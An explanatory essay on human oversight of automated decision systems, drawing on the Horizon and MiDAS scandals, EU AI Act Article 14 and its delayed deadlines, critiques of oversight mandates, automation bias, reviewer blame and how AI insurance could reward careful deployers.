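A system can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year the software reports false shortfalls at 50 of 10,000 branches, while subpostmasters steal from 20 others. The software is right about 99.5% of branches, yet 50 of the 70 shortfalls, or 71%, are software errors. The Post Office needed to find out how many of its actual shortfalls were software errors, and it could have started by comparing complaints across branches. Many subpostmasters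 later testified that its staff had instead told them nobody else was having problems.

English law made the error harder to correct. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A defendant can challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault logs that might have supported a challenge. The presumption was still the law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it in criminal cases. Reform is difficult because a rule requiring proof for every computer record would also cover text messages and breath tests.

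From October 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to compare records of unemployment claims and automatically find people guilty of fraud when the records didn't match. The state demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 62,784 of these findings.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
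|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The cases were not randomly divided, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. Even with people involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

In both scandals, the institution collected money on the basis of automated accusations, and the accused were harmed when those accusations were wrong. A deployer in that position has little financial reason to look for errors. It should have to show the system's error rate on a random sample of accusations before it acts on them.

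### The EU's duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but probably not an agent that enters invoices. The clauses, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, are as follows:

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | The system's design, including its interface, must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use |
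| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | Measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in, or specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to notice when it goes wrong |
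| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to stay aware of the risk of automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar, leaving it in a safe state |
| 14(5) | When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it |

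The double-check requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, and a false match can do particular harm in these areas. Where the requirement does apply, the two checks are most useful if neither person knows the other's answer.

Clause 14(4)(b) is the most unusual, and probably the hardest to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and the conditions of its use cause the bias. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since doctors with 20 hours of training on AI still did much worse when its advice was wrong. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux says a company can comply by giving its overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad and ticking a box,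 or by testing whether the overseer then acts on the instructions, which is slower and more expensive. A company can run that test with seeded errors.

None of these duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before the first deadline:

- **December 2, 2027:** systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring.
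- **August 2, 2028:** systems that are part of products with their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.
- **August 2, 2030:** older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Other systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An AI agent can change every few weeks, so whether it has to comply will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

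One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development. Companies know that oversight must be "effective", but no standard yet sets out how to show it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. Deployers could use the extra time to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch, which they will need to know whatever the standards require.

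### Whether oversight duties can do harm

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people usually can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. The requirement then gives a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty system by saying a person will check it, then blame that person when the check fails.

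Each half of the objection has some support. Laux says on the podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear a human is in the loop, so the trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people treat oversight as a panacea. On blame, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has described a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator absorbs responsibility for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Laux gives the example of the two Boeing airliner crashes in which people first suspected the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

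One reply is that reviewers do catch errors when they have evidence and time. A lawyer, for example, can find an invented case in a minute. A second reply is that removing the duty would not remove the faulty systems. Michigan's software made most of its false accusations with no human involved. Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that its first clause puts a duty on the system's designers, before the article mentions the person watching it.

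Green would keep oversight, but wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts. This is close to Laux's wish to test overseers instead of only instructing them. The main disagreement is over whether a law should accept the presence of a reviewer as a safeguard. The experiments on reviewers strongly support Green here, because an untested reviewer may catch four errors in five or only one in seven.

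In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. An employer that punished one of them would be punishing ordinary performance, and the fault would lie with whoever designed the approval process. This suggests that reviewers can fairly be blamed for an error if most competent people would have caught it with the same time, information and authority to refuse. A deployer that has tested its reviewers with seeded errors can use the results to check whether most would have caught it.

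### What insurers offer

Insurance premiums that reflect the risk of machine errors could reward careful deployers. In 2025, the company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy depends on a measured track record. But it may not cover errors that occur at the expected rate, so losses from a chatbot that had always been wrong about one fare might not be covered.

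Bauer (2026) reports in *Insuring the Fallback* that some AI policies now have limits in the tens of millions per organisation, while general liability policies began to carry clauses excluding generative AI in January 2026. A deployer's ordinary insurance may therefore no longer cover an agent's mistakes, so the deployer should read the exclusions before reducing human review.

Bauer's main argument is about how insurance affects reputation. A firm that checks its AI's work well can show this by promising to pay clients for any error it misses, because the same promise would cost a careless firm more. Suppose the AI fails on 1% of jobs, and the firm promises €100,000 for each failure it doesn't catch. A careful firm that misses 20% of failures expects to pay €200 per job, and a careless one that misses 60% expects to pay €600. The promise is informative because of this €400 difference.

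Suppose both firms insure 90% of the promise at the same premium. The difference in what they expect to pay falls to €40, and the careless firm can afford to imitate the careful one. If the insurer audits its customers and charges each according to its actual catch rate, the difference returns to €400. If the audit identifies the firm's type only half the time, the difference is €220. More insurance therefore doesn't help clients find careful firms unless the insurer checks how they work.

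This is theory, with no data on real policies. Bauer also works for a compliance consultancy, which could benefit if insurers demanded more audits. The reasoning is sound, but an audit of training logs and staffing might still reward firms for paperwork. An insurer would learn more by seeding errors itself, since the firm could not choose easy ones.
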